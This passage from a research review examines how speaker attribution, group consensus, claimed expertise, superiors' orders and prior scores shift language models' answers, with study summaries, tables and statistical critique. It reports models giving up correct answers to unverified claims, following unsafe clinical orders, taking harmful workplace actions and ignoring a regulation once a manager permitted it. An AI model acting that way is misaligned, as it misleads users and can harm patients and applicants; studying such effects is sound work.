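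This supports the view that most of the effect is informational. A model seems to treat an asserted answer as evidence, whether or not it is attributed to a person. But that evidence isn't necessarily good. By Bayes' rule, a sentence of unknown origin should seldom overturn an answer the model is highly confident in.

The models were often confident in the answers they later changed. When a correct answer changed, the model had initially given it an average probability of 0.90 and the wrong option 0.06. Afterwards, the model gave its new answer an average of 0.92. These shifts are too large for near-ties to explain most of the changes.

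The models' explanations for changing their answers revealed little. When answers changed with no speaker involved, 95 percent of the explanations argued from the content of the question, 1.4 percent acknowledged reconsidering the answer, and 2.9 percent cited other people or a consensus that did not appear in the prompt.

The averages also don't show that the direction of the effect differed between models. Attributing text to numbered people raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful revision rate from 68.6 percent without a speaker to 77.8 percent, and Gemma-2-9B also followed people more than text without a speaker. The same labels lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 91.8 to 60.9 percent. Three of the six models belong to the Qwen family, and all three followed people less than text without a speaker, so the overall average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

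All six models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and several generations old. Greater size did not help within the Qwen family, where the speaker-free rate rose from 62.1 percent in the smallest model to 91.8 percent in the largest. This is a reason not to assume that scale solves the problem, but we can't infer from three small models how the most capable ones behave.

### Asch's experiment on frontier models

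In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others matched it. Before each person answered, several actors posing as participants gave the same wrong answer. The task was so easy that when someone repeated the actors' answer, Asch could attribute the mistake to the group's influence.

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted this test for six of the most capable models available in October 2026, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They replaced the lines with ten sentences, each missing a word. Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, each time in a new conversation. Words that it used at least 5 times counted as its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never used, with meanings close to, somewhat like or far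 from that of its most frequent word.

The main test was a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers. The model answered 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word it picked less often. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured the net effect, the rise in that word's share of the answers.

One sentence describes a student who can't shake a feeling of ______ when she sees trigonometry problems on an exam. Without seeing other participants' answers, GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread". It chose "anxiety" 22 percent of the time after one participant chose it, 66 percent after two and 96 percent after five, but only 68 percent after ten. It never chose "excitement", even when all ten participants did.

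The other models showed broadly the same pattern. When the group chose another of the model's preferred words, the average shift was 22 points with one participant and 49 points with ten. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points for a word close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 points for a somewhat similar word and zero for a distant one. Most of the increase came with the first five participants, and adding five more changed the average by less than 3 points.

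With ten participants and two preferred words, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A group could also make a model less likely to choose the group's word. One model chose "deserted" for an almost empty gallery 43 percent of the time when alone, but only 2 percent after ten participants had chosen it.

The way the researchers picked the group's word slightly exaggerates some shifts. If a model is truly split 50–50, one word will usually look less popular in the first 100 trials by chance, with about 46 percent of the choices on average. If the trials were run again, that word's share would tend to return towards 50 percent, which would look like a 4-point shift even without any social influence. This matters only for near ties and can't explain average shifts of 22 to 49 points.

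Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate shifts between preferred words with informational influence, and shifts to words the model had never used with something closer to normative influence. The second label is doubtful because a word can be suitable without appearing in 100 attempts, and a model may take other people's choice of it as evidence that it fits. The design also doesn't vary whether the model would gain approval by agreeing, whereas the experiment by Bito and colleagues did so by using named and secret ballots.

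Following the group was also rarely a mistake in this test. "Anxiety" and "dread" both fit the sentence, much as two triage levels were acceptable in a borderline medical case. In both experiments, other people's opinions mainly moved models between plausible answers. Models never moved towards distant words, which suggests that frontier models can resist a unanimous group on an easy question when the group's answer clashes with their own. But Hu and Qu's small models often gave up correct answers held with high confidence. Those models were also older and faced harder questions, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

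Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not include a speaker-free version either. Their prompts always listed the group's word beside "Participant 1", "Participant 2" and so on, so the shifts of 22 to 49 points combine the influence of other participants with the effect of seeing the word again. Running the same sentences without the participant labels would show how much of the shift depends on those labels. Hu and Qu measured their floor using option probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for frontier models, but 100 repeated answers per question would serve the same purpose.

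## How much does authority add?

The remark about the swollen calf could come from someone more important than a friend. The prompt might contain "A vascular surgeon thinks it's nothing serious", "I'm a doctor, and I think it's nothing serious" or "The head of the department says to send this patient home." Researchers call all of these "authority", but each statement gives a model a different reason to change its answer.

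The surgeon's title is plausible evidence, because surgeons are right about swollen legs more often than friends are. A user's claim to be a doctor is weaker evidence, because nobody has checked it and it comes from the person the model is supposed to help. The department head's order contains no information about the leg, so it is pressure unless the head has the right to make the decision, as a manager might when choosing a supplier.

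Authority adds the difference between the effect of a statement attributed to an authority and the effect of the same statement with no speaker. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the expert panel added only 12.9 percentage points.

### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj kept an answer the same and changed only who had given it. They asked four models 900 yes-or-no questions, 300 each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. They added a sentence saying that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. A random draw made that answer correct half the time, so the experts were no more accurate than the friends.

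The table shows how often the models agreed with a group of nine that was wrong.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5 points |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 23.5 points |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 25.2 points |

Friends had about as much influence as other models, with differences of no more than 2 percentage points. The 16 percent for other models overstates their influence, because a model that would have gotten a yes-or-no question wrong anyway is also counted as agreeing with a wrong group. With no group in the prompt, the models missed 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions. Nine other models therefore raised the error rate by about 5 points, and nine experts raised it by about 25.

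In a second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. When the tested model changed its original answer, the odds that it switched to the human's answer were 14.45 times as high if the human was an expert rather than a friend. That ratio excludes the answers that stayed the same, which were the majority. On the reading questions, the models switched to the expert's answer about 6.5 percent of the time and to the friend's about 1.6 percent. When the human was a friend, most switches were to the language model's answer.

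The models had no information about the random draw, so following the experts was not unreasonable. By Bayes' rule, two independent experts who are each right 90 percent of the time should overturn an answer to which a model assigns a 90 percent probability. Yet when nine experts all gave the same wrong answer, the models rejected it on more than 60 percent of the reading and reasoning questions. This was justified for the reading questions, because the prompt included a passage about the topic.

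Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's title in finer steps. They added one line to exam questions saying that someone with a given title thought the answer was, for example, B. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3 percent of one set of medical questions right without this line. The table shows how the added line changed its accuracy.

| Who endorsed the answer | Endorsed answer correct | Endorsed answer wrong |
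|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

Endorsements from people with higher titles raised accuracy more when they were correct and lowered it more when they were wrong, as we would expect if the model treated titles as evidence. The student's correct endorsements lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model took a beginner's choice as a reason to pick a different answer. However, Mammen and colleagues read the answers directly from the option probabilities, without letting the model write out its reasoning first. A model designed to reason step by step might give less weight to titles in normal use.

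### A wrong diagnosis with and without a specialist

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested the same wrong suggestion with and without an expert's authority, a comparison that many studies of authority leave out. They gave five chatbots 200 cases involving the mouth and jaw, half of them with an image, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Each chatbot received each case three times, in separate sessions. One version had no suggestion. Another added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis. The third added that an oral and maxillofacial radiologist "has stated that this finding is consistent with" the same wrong diagnosis.

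| Accuracy | No suggestion | Bare wrong suggestion | Specialist's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| All five | 58.8% | 47.8% | 35.5% |

The bare suggestion lowered accuracy by 11 points, and the specialist's endorsement lowered it by another 12.3, so the suggestion alone accounted for almost half of the total loss. The endorsement roughly doubled the rate at which chatbots followed the cue, from 21 to 43 percent (odds ratio 2.92, 95 percent confidence interval 2.52 to 3.37).

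The specialist's title may not account for the whole increase, because "has stated" also sounds more certain than "is thought to be." Comparing two equally tentative versions would help to separate the effect of the title from the effect of certainty. One would say "One view is that this finding is consistent with" the wrong diagnosis, and the other would attribute the same view to a radiologist.

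Deferring to a radiologist would often be sensible here, although Geduk and colleagues call these changes sycophancy. The chatbots were right only 59 percent of the time by themselves, and a real radiologist who had examined the case would probably do better. Two specialists had also checked that each wrong diagnosis was plausible. The chatbots' stated confidence is more worrying. With the specialist's suggestion, it averaged 77 out of 100, although only 35.5 percent of the answers were correct, and it was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

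### When the user claims to be the expert

*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. Each model answered every question in a neutral version and in one where the user claimed relevant expertise and confidently asserted a wrong option. On medical questions, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, false claim | Gave the asserted wrong answer | Switched to it |
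|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.0% | 3.5% | 94.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 18.4% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80.6% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.1% | 48.3% | 40.2% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 75.7% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 70.5% | 16.1% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 83.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
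| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 92.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Çelebi and colleagues rank the models by follow rate, which is how often a model gave the asserted wrong answer. This rate includes questions where the model had already chosen that answer in the neutral version. These matches should occur on about a third of the questions a model gets wrong in the neutral version, because the researchers picked the asserted answer at random from three wrong options. The last column, calculated from their counts, excludes them. GPT-5 gave the asserted answer 47 times, but it had already chosen it in 35 of those cases.

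Every version of the questions that asserted the wrong option also claimed expertise. The results therefore measure the effect of a confident wrong statement by a user, and we can't tell how much the claimed expertise contributed.

Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that newer models can still defer to authority, despite GPT-5's resistance. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, they asked eight models trivia questions and attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok 4.20, the increases were 79.6 and 0.8 points, respectively.

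One possible explanation is that developers have trained models not to give in to users, and that this training doesn't carry over to outside sources. The wording may also contribute, since "verified" implies somebody has checked the answer, whereas the user was only "pretty sure". When Kumar and Chopra varied how authoritative the source sounded, a hedged suggestion had the smallest effect on all five open models they tested, and a verified source had the largest.

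### Orders from a superior

Rank can affect a model's decisions even when credentials have little effect. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate film reviews, then showed each copy the other's ratings. When the copies differed only in credentials, their rates of deference differed by 6 points, which could easily be chance. Barkett then made one copy a senior team leader whose judgment took precedence and the other a junior trainee. The junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59 percent of trials, and the senior moved towards the junior's in 24 percent.

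In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models respond to unsafe orders in a hospital setting, collecting 10,096,800 outputs from 20 models. The researchers wrote some cases as short stories and took others from 100 real discharge recommendations. In one of these, a patient's notes contained a recommendation to repeat blood tests within a week, and the prompt then included a request not to arrange them, to reduce workload. The model chose from four actions, two unsafe and two safe.

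In the authority condition, the prompt also included an explicit command from a superior. Some prompts added a reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with patient safety.

| Harmful choices | Control | Order from a superior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, no reminder | 14.3% | 16.0% | 1.7 points |
| All cases, with reminder | 8.3% | 9.6% | 1.3 points |
| Written cases, no reminder | 8.8% | 10.5% | 1.7 points |
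| Discharge cases, no reminder | 44.4% | 48.6% | 4.2 points |

The effect of authority was statistically significant, but significance depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the effect. If each condition has n independent outputs, the uncertainty in the 1.7-point difference is

standard error = √[(0.160 × 0.840 + 0.143 × 0.857) / n]

With 1,000 outputs per condition, the standard error is 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 1.7 points. With 300,000 per condition, which is closer to the scale of this study, the standard error is 0.09 points and chance is no longer a credible explanation, but the larger sample doesn't make the 1.7-point difference any bigger.

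The formula also overstates how much the researchers learned, because they ran the same cases with 20 models, several wordings and ten repeats, and their statistical model allowed for differences between AI models but not between cases. Their percentages are also not fully consistent. They report an overall harm rate of 16.6 percent without a reminder, which is higher than the rate in any single condition, and an average can't be higher than all the rates that go into it.

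Without a safety reminder, the models made 143 harmful choices per 1,000 decisions in the control condition and 160 under orders. Removing the order would therefore leave 89 percent of the harmful choices. The control rate is high partly because the control prompt already contains the unsafe request, and the order adds only a superior's command to carry it out. The safety reminder had a larger effect than the order, cutting harmful choices under orders by 6.4 percentage points.

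The answer format may also have raised the control rate. Omar and colleagues labelled the unsafe actions A and B and the safe ones C and D, and about nine-tenths of the harmful choices were A. If some models tended to pick the first option, that would add harmful choices in every condition, including the control.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), another large experiment, found a similarly small effect. It asked 30 models with access to workplace software to do clearly harmful things, such as hiding female job applicants from a recruiter. Invoking a superior raised the rate of harmful actions from 12.3 to 14.8 percent. Instructions to refuse unethical requests reduced the rates to 2.4 percent without a superior and 3.0 percent with one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in any of their 6,480 trials, so there was no effect of authority to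 measure in these models.

Orders can have a much larger effect when the rule against the action is vague. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a toner cartridge supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The researchers told the models that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000, and in some versions of the prompt they described the fines. With no manager and no mention of fines, the models chose a certified supplier 19 to 100 percent of the time. When a manager had authorised employees to use any supplier, the rate was zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine.

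Some of those combinations had low rates even without the manager's permission. When the fine was small, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8 percent of the time. The permission was also arguably relevant, since managers often decide which suppliers to use and the prompt did not say that the regulation required a certificate. An urgent deadline was a stronger pressure than authority. With the same vague rule and a small fine, it cut every model's rate to 9 percent or less. When an employee said they knew the regulation and were overruling it, one model, GPT-OSS, still chose a certified supplier 67 percent of the time.

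### Why the estimates differ so much

Authority seems to add between 0 and 80 points, depending on the study and the model. Much of this range comes from differences in the control condition. Çelebi and colleagues and Kumar and Chopra compared an authoritative wrong answer with no suggestion at all, so their figures include the effect of seeing that answer. Geduk and colleagues also tested the suggestion with no authority attached. Without that control, they would have reported a loss of 23 points instead of 12.

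Seeing a suggested answer probably matters most when the model has to answer in its own words. A multiple-choice question already lists the wrong option, but in an open-ended question, a suggested diagnosis may be one the model would not have considered. Every version of the hospital and workplace experiments included the harmful request, so authority could add less.

A cue can also change the answer more often in harder cases. GPT-5 gave the asserted wrong answer to 3.6 percent of the main PARROT questions, where its neutral accuracy was 92 percent. On 100 harder questions that it answered in its own words, its neutral accuracy was 58 percent and it gave the asserted wrong answer to 14 percent. The hospital results fit the threshold model described earlier. An order multiplied the odds of a harmful choice by about 1.2 in both sets of cases, but it added more percentage points in the discharge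 cases because the models already chose the harmful action almost half the time without one.

Newer models often resist authority better, but only some kinds of it. GPT-4 switched to the user's wrong answer 71 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 4 percent, yet the later GPT-5.4 still followed a verified source on many trivia questions. For Gemini, the effect depended heavily on the task. A verified source had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got only 3 percent of the trivia questions wrong without it, although the researchers were unable to score nearly a quarter of its answers. On the radiology cases, which Gemini 3 got wrong 35 percent of the time unaided, a specialist's false suggestion halved its accuracy.

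## Do models anchor on irrelevant numbers and earlier judgments?

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, report that the estimates were 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. Tversky and Kahneman used the term anchoring for this tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even if it has nothing to do with the answer.

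Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the usual measure, the anchoring index, in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose people estimate the number of bridges in a city. The median estimate is 460 after an anchor of 200 and 620 after an anchor of 1,000. The index is (620 − 460) / (1,000 − 200) = 160 / 800 = 0.2, so the estimates moved a fifth as far as the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

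Researchers also use "anchoring" when the anchor is another person's estimate or an earlier decision about a different case. Unlike a random number, which is nobody's opinion, another person's estimate is a social cue, and it may be good evidence. An earlier decision is a social cue if the prompt presents it as someone's choice. In medical studies, the anchor is often a reported opinion, such as the friend's remark in the ChatGPT Health experiment.

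### The same number from two sources

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang compared prompts that said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator with prompts that attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source".

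Jhang calculated the index for each question and then averaged it over the questions. The index uses the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, so it compares proportional differences instead of absolute ones. The table shows the results when the models gave a single estimate. The last column shows how often they already knew the answers to ten other questions in a pilot.

| Model | Random number | "Reliable" source | Answers known in pilot |
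|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.09, well below the human range of about 0.3 to 0.6. The results for the other two models are too imprecise to interpret. For example, Qwen's interval for random numbers runs from about −0.2 to 2.2.

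The source had a much larger effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude. GPT's index of 0.43 means its estimates were about 42 percent higher after the high figure than after the low one. Some of this effect is reasonable, since a reliable source should influence a model that can't answer a question by itself. But if the pilot is a fair guide, the index would have been only about 0.2 if GPT had copied the source just on those questions, so the source probably also affected its estimates on questions it could answer by itself.

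Most of the questions came from a dataset that Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. Jhang reports that they tested 11 models and found larger models and reasoning models less susceptible to anchors. The near-zero results for random numbers fit that pattern, though Jhang's newer models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

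### Scores from an earlier judge

Companies often use one language model to grade another's output, and the grader's prompt may include a score from an earlier round. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether such scores affect the new grade. They wrote 20 tasks, such as summaries and code reviews, with one fixed answer each. Eight models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt described the answer as a revision and included an attempt number and a "prior score" that the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

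Adding this information lowered the average grade for all eight models, and the 95 percent interval for the change excluded zero for seven of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of answers that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The two larger Llama models hardly changed.

A low earlier score is a social cue if the earlier judge was a person, and a closely related cue if it was another model. The graders weren't told that the scores were random, so marking an answer down was not necessarily irrational. But they had the answer itself, and a failing grade for an earlier draft is weak evidence of a revision's quality. The prompt added the attempt number along with the score, so Kapetanovic and colleagues can't attribute the whole effect to the score.

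The anchoring index compares high anchors only with low ones, so it is zero if every anchor lowers a grade by the same amount. On one creative-writing task, the average grade GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The probability of a grade starting with 4 rose from 7 to almost 100 percent, and it was practically the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Detecting this drop requires a version of the prompt without an anchor.

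On a different task, grading a summary about relativity, a warning to disregard earlier scores removed only one of the two effects. Without the warning, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new grade by 0.27 points, an index of 0.27. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the grade was still 0.46 points lower than when the model saw no information about earlier attempts. Without the warning, that drop was 0.43 points. The index does not measure this drop, so reporting the index alone would wrongly suggest that the warning had solved the problem.

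The same warning worked better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 real marketing messages into three categories, and the researchers added a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier judgment. The wrong label cut accuracy from 76 to 68 percent. With the warning, accuracy was 74 percent whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. The warning was tested on only one numerical task, so these results don't establish that warnings work for categories and fail for scores.

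### One student's outcome and the next student's chances

In sequential anchoring, the outcome of one case affects the decision on the next. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, tested this with college admissions. They told the model to act as an admissions officer, showed it a previous student's profile with the decision ("admit" or "reject"), and asked it to decide on a second student. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the first student's outcome.

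| Model | Second student admitted after "admit" | Second student admitted after "reject" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.2% | 13.0% | +11.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.7% | 12.9% | +0.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 70.3% | −24.3 points |

GPT-4o tended to repeat the previous decision, while Llama 3 70B tended to do the opposite. He and Liu suggest that reversals like Llama's may come from overcorrection. Both patterns could also be sensible. Rejecting a good student suggests that the college's standards are high, which would make a second rejection more likely. But if the college has few places, admitting one student leaves less room for the next, which would favour the opposite pattern. The prompt mentions neither standards nor places, so it left the relevance of the earlier decision unclear.

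The researchers could have made the earlier decision less relevant by stating the admission standard and saying that places were unlimited. They also didn't test a version that omitted the first student, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o became more lenient after an admission or stricter after a rejection.

The effect was larger when the prompt described GPT-4o as having an agreeable personality. The model then admitted 66.7 percent of students after an admission and 32.9 percent after a rejection, a gap of 34 points instead of 11. Part of the increase may be because more applicants were now near the cut-off, where any cue changes more decisions. However, the pooled odds ratio also rose, from about 2.1 to 4.1.

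Sequential anchoring is a practical problem for any system that puts many cases into one conversation, because an applicant's chances may depend on who came before. Conjoint experiments can avoid this carry-over by starting a new conversation for each case.

### Does the model recognise the experiment?

Many textbooks and articles describe the wheel-of-fortune experiment, so language models' training data probably include repeated accounts of it. This problem, called contamination, occurs when training data include a test or its answers. A model that recognises the experiment may imitate the original participants or avoid their well-known mistake. It may also recall the answer to the question. In any of these cases, the result does not reliably show how the model would handle an unfamiliar task.

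One remedy is to write new questions. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used alternative questions and anchor pairs to rely less on material that models might have memorised. The study still found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, although the effects varied widely in size. However, a model might still recognise the structure of an experiment even when the questions are new.

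In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tried to separate a model's recognition of an experiment from its susceptibility to the effect being tested. The study varied two things independently. The task was either the textbook version or an equivalent with invented content, and the prompt either named the experiment, for example as a replication of Asch's conformity study, or presented it as routine work. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model may be acting out what it has read. If the effect disappears when the content is new, memory of the textbook version is a likely explanation.

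The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no personality description. Framing is the difference in how often the model chose the safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains rather than losses. Sunk cost is the increase in how often it continued a failing project because of money already spent.

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
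|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Sunk cost | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The model followed a unanimous wrong group only when the prompt named the experiment. Even then, it sometimes stated the correct answer before giving the group's answer instead, which looks more like playing the part of a participant than misjudging the lines. When the experiment was unnamed, the model probably didn't avoid the mistake by recognising the textbook task, because it made no such mistakes on the invented version either.

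The two Llama models in the conformity test almost never followed the group, even when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm, cooperative and fond of harmony, the model conformed 46 percent of the time on the textbook task but only 4 percent on the invented one. We would expect this gap if the model were recalling Asch's study.

Telling a model the name of an experiment isn't quite the same as the model recognising it unaided. The word "conformity" could also act as an instruction to conform. Bose proposes testing this with false labels, such as telling a model that a conformity task is an anchoring study, but did not run that test.

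Anchoring depended on whether the model could already answer the question, not on the label. The anchor had no effect when it could, and the model more or less copied the anchor when the question concerned an invented quantity. Copying is not clearly an error in that case, since the anchor was the only number available. People anchor when they know something about the answer but are unsure, and Bose had no questions of that kind. The anchoring, framing and sunk-cost results all come from this one model, so other models may behave differently.

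### The 2,430 versions of one experiment

Bose obtained anchoring indices of 0 and 1 from the same model by changing the questions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, examined how much an anchoring result can depend on such choices. The study crossed nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with:

- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or neither)
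- three distances between the anchors and the answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor (in a comparison, embedded in the text or as an incidental detail)
- five questions
- two rules for outliers (keep or exclude them)

This gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to more than 1. A researcher could pick a defensible specification and report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring. A result that held for three models could also be misleading if the researcher had tested nine models.

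Vaccaro does not rank the choices by how much they moved the index. The design includes every combination of choices, so researchers could compute this ranking from the released data by averaging the index over all the other choices, as with an AMCE.

Some of the spread is probably noise. If chance alone separates two medians by 40, the index is 0.05 when the anchors are 800 apart but 0.4 when they are 100 apart. Some of the spread must also reflect real differences between models and questions. One index from one set-up is therefore weak evidence about models in general. The range doesn't show that anchoring in models is an illusion, and Vaccaro makes no claim either way.

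Vaccaro's solution is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after many well-known findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97 percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. For AI experiments, Vaccaro proposes registering the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers.

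The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report one. This reply is convincing for honest researchers, but a dishonest one could run the experiments first and then register the version that worked. The proposed template asks how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, which makes this harder to do without lying. Publishing the code wouldn't solve the problem, because others could repeat the reported version but wouldn't see the abandoned ones.

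A single registered version can still be unrepresentative, so researchers can instead register a grid of models, prompts and questions, along with a rule for combining the results. This costs more, but researchers can run a few thousand versions with language models, which they can rarely do with people.

Jhang published a preregistration of the study's hypotheses and rules in October 2026, before the main data collection, and later disclosed several changes, including one made after an automatic software update blocked the first GPT-6.1 Sol run. Of the 45 planned tests across all the experiments, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction, and none of those 11 concerned anchoring. The pilot had shown that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer most of the questions correctly, so under the registered rules its anchoring results were only descriptive. Another study would need to confirm its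 index of 0.43 for a reliable source.

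## When do cues strengthen or weaken one another?

A prompt can contain several cues. The message about the swollen calf might mention a friend who says it's nothing and a receptionist who agrees, and the receptionist's opinion may affect the model's decision more or less than it would have alone. An interaction occurs when one cue's effect depends on the level of another cue or on the case. Measuring an interaction between two cues takes four versions of each base case: one with neither cue, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

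Suppose a model accepts these shares of job applications:

| | No endorsement | Manager's endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| **No remark** | 10% | 20% |
| **Neighbour's remark** | 20% | 36% |

The interaction is a difference of differences:

interaction = (36 − 20) − (20 − 10) = +6 percentage points

Whether the two cues strengthen or weaken each other depends on the scale. In percentage points they strengthen each other, because the endorsement adds 16 points to the acceptance rate with the remark and only 10 without it. In relative terms they weaken each other, because the endorsement doubles the acceptance rate without the remark but multiplies it by only 1.8 with it. On the odds scale, neither cue changes the other's effect. The odds of acceptance are 10/90 = 0.111 with neither cue, 20/80 = 0.25 with one and 36/64 = 0.5625 with both. Each cue therefore multiplies the odds by 2.25 whether or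 not the other is present, and the interaction in log-odds is zero.

Researchers who claim that two cues amplify each other therefore need to state which scale they are using. A company that wants to know how many extra applicants get through needs the effect in percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether a neighbour's remark changes how the AI model treats an endorsement should prefer log-odds. This is because one cue can increase another's effect in percentage points just by moving applications closer to the cut-off, as the threshold model predicts. But if an endorsement helps an applicant without the remark and hurts the same applicant with it, the cues interact on every scale.

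### Interactions without a natural baseline

The figure of +6 treats "neither cue" as the starting point, but many attributes in conjoint experiments have no obvious starting point. An endorsement might come from a friend, a surgeon or a manager, for example. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, show that comparisons between ordinary interactions then depend on which level the researcher picks as the baseline. They propose the average marginal interaction effect, or AMIE:

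AMIE = effect of the combination − average effect of cue A − average effect of cue B

Each average effect is an AMCE, so it averages over all levels of the other cue. If each cue in the example appears in half the prompts, its average effect is 13 points, midway between 10 and 16. The table shows both measures, in percentage points, with two baselines.

| Combination | Ordinary interaction, baseline "neither" | Ordinary interaction, baseline "remark only" | AMIE, baseline "neither" | AMIE, baseline "remark only" |
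|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Remark only | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Endorsement only | 0 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Both | +6 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

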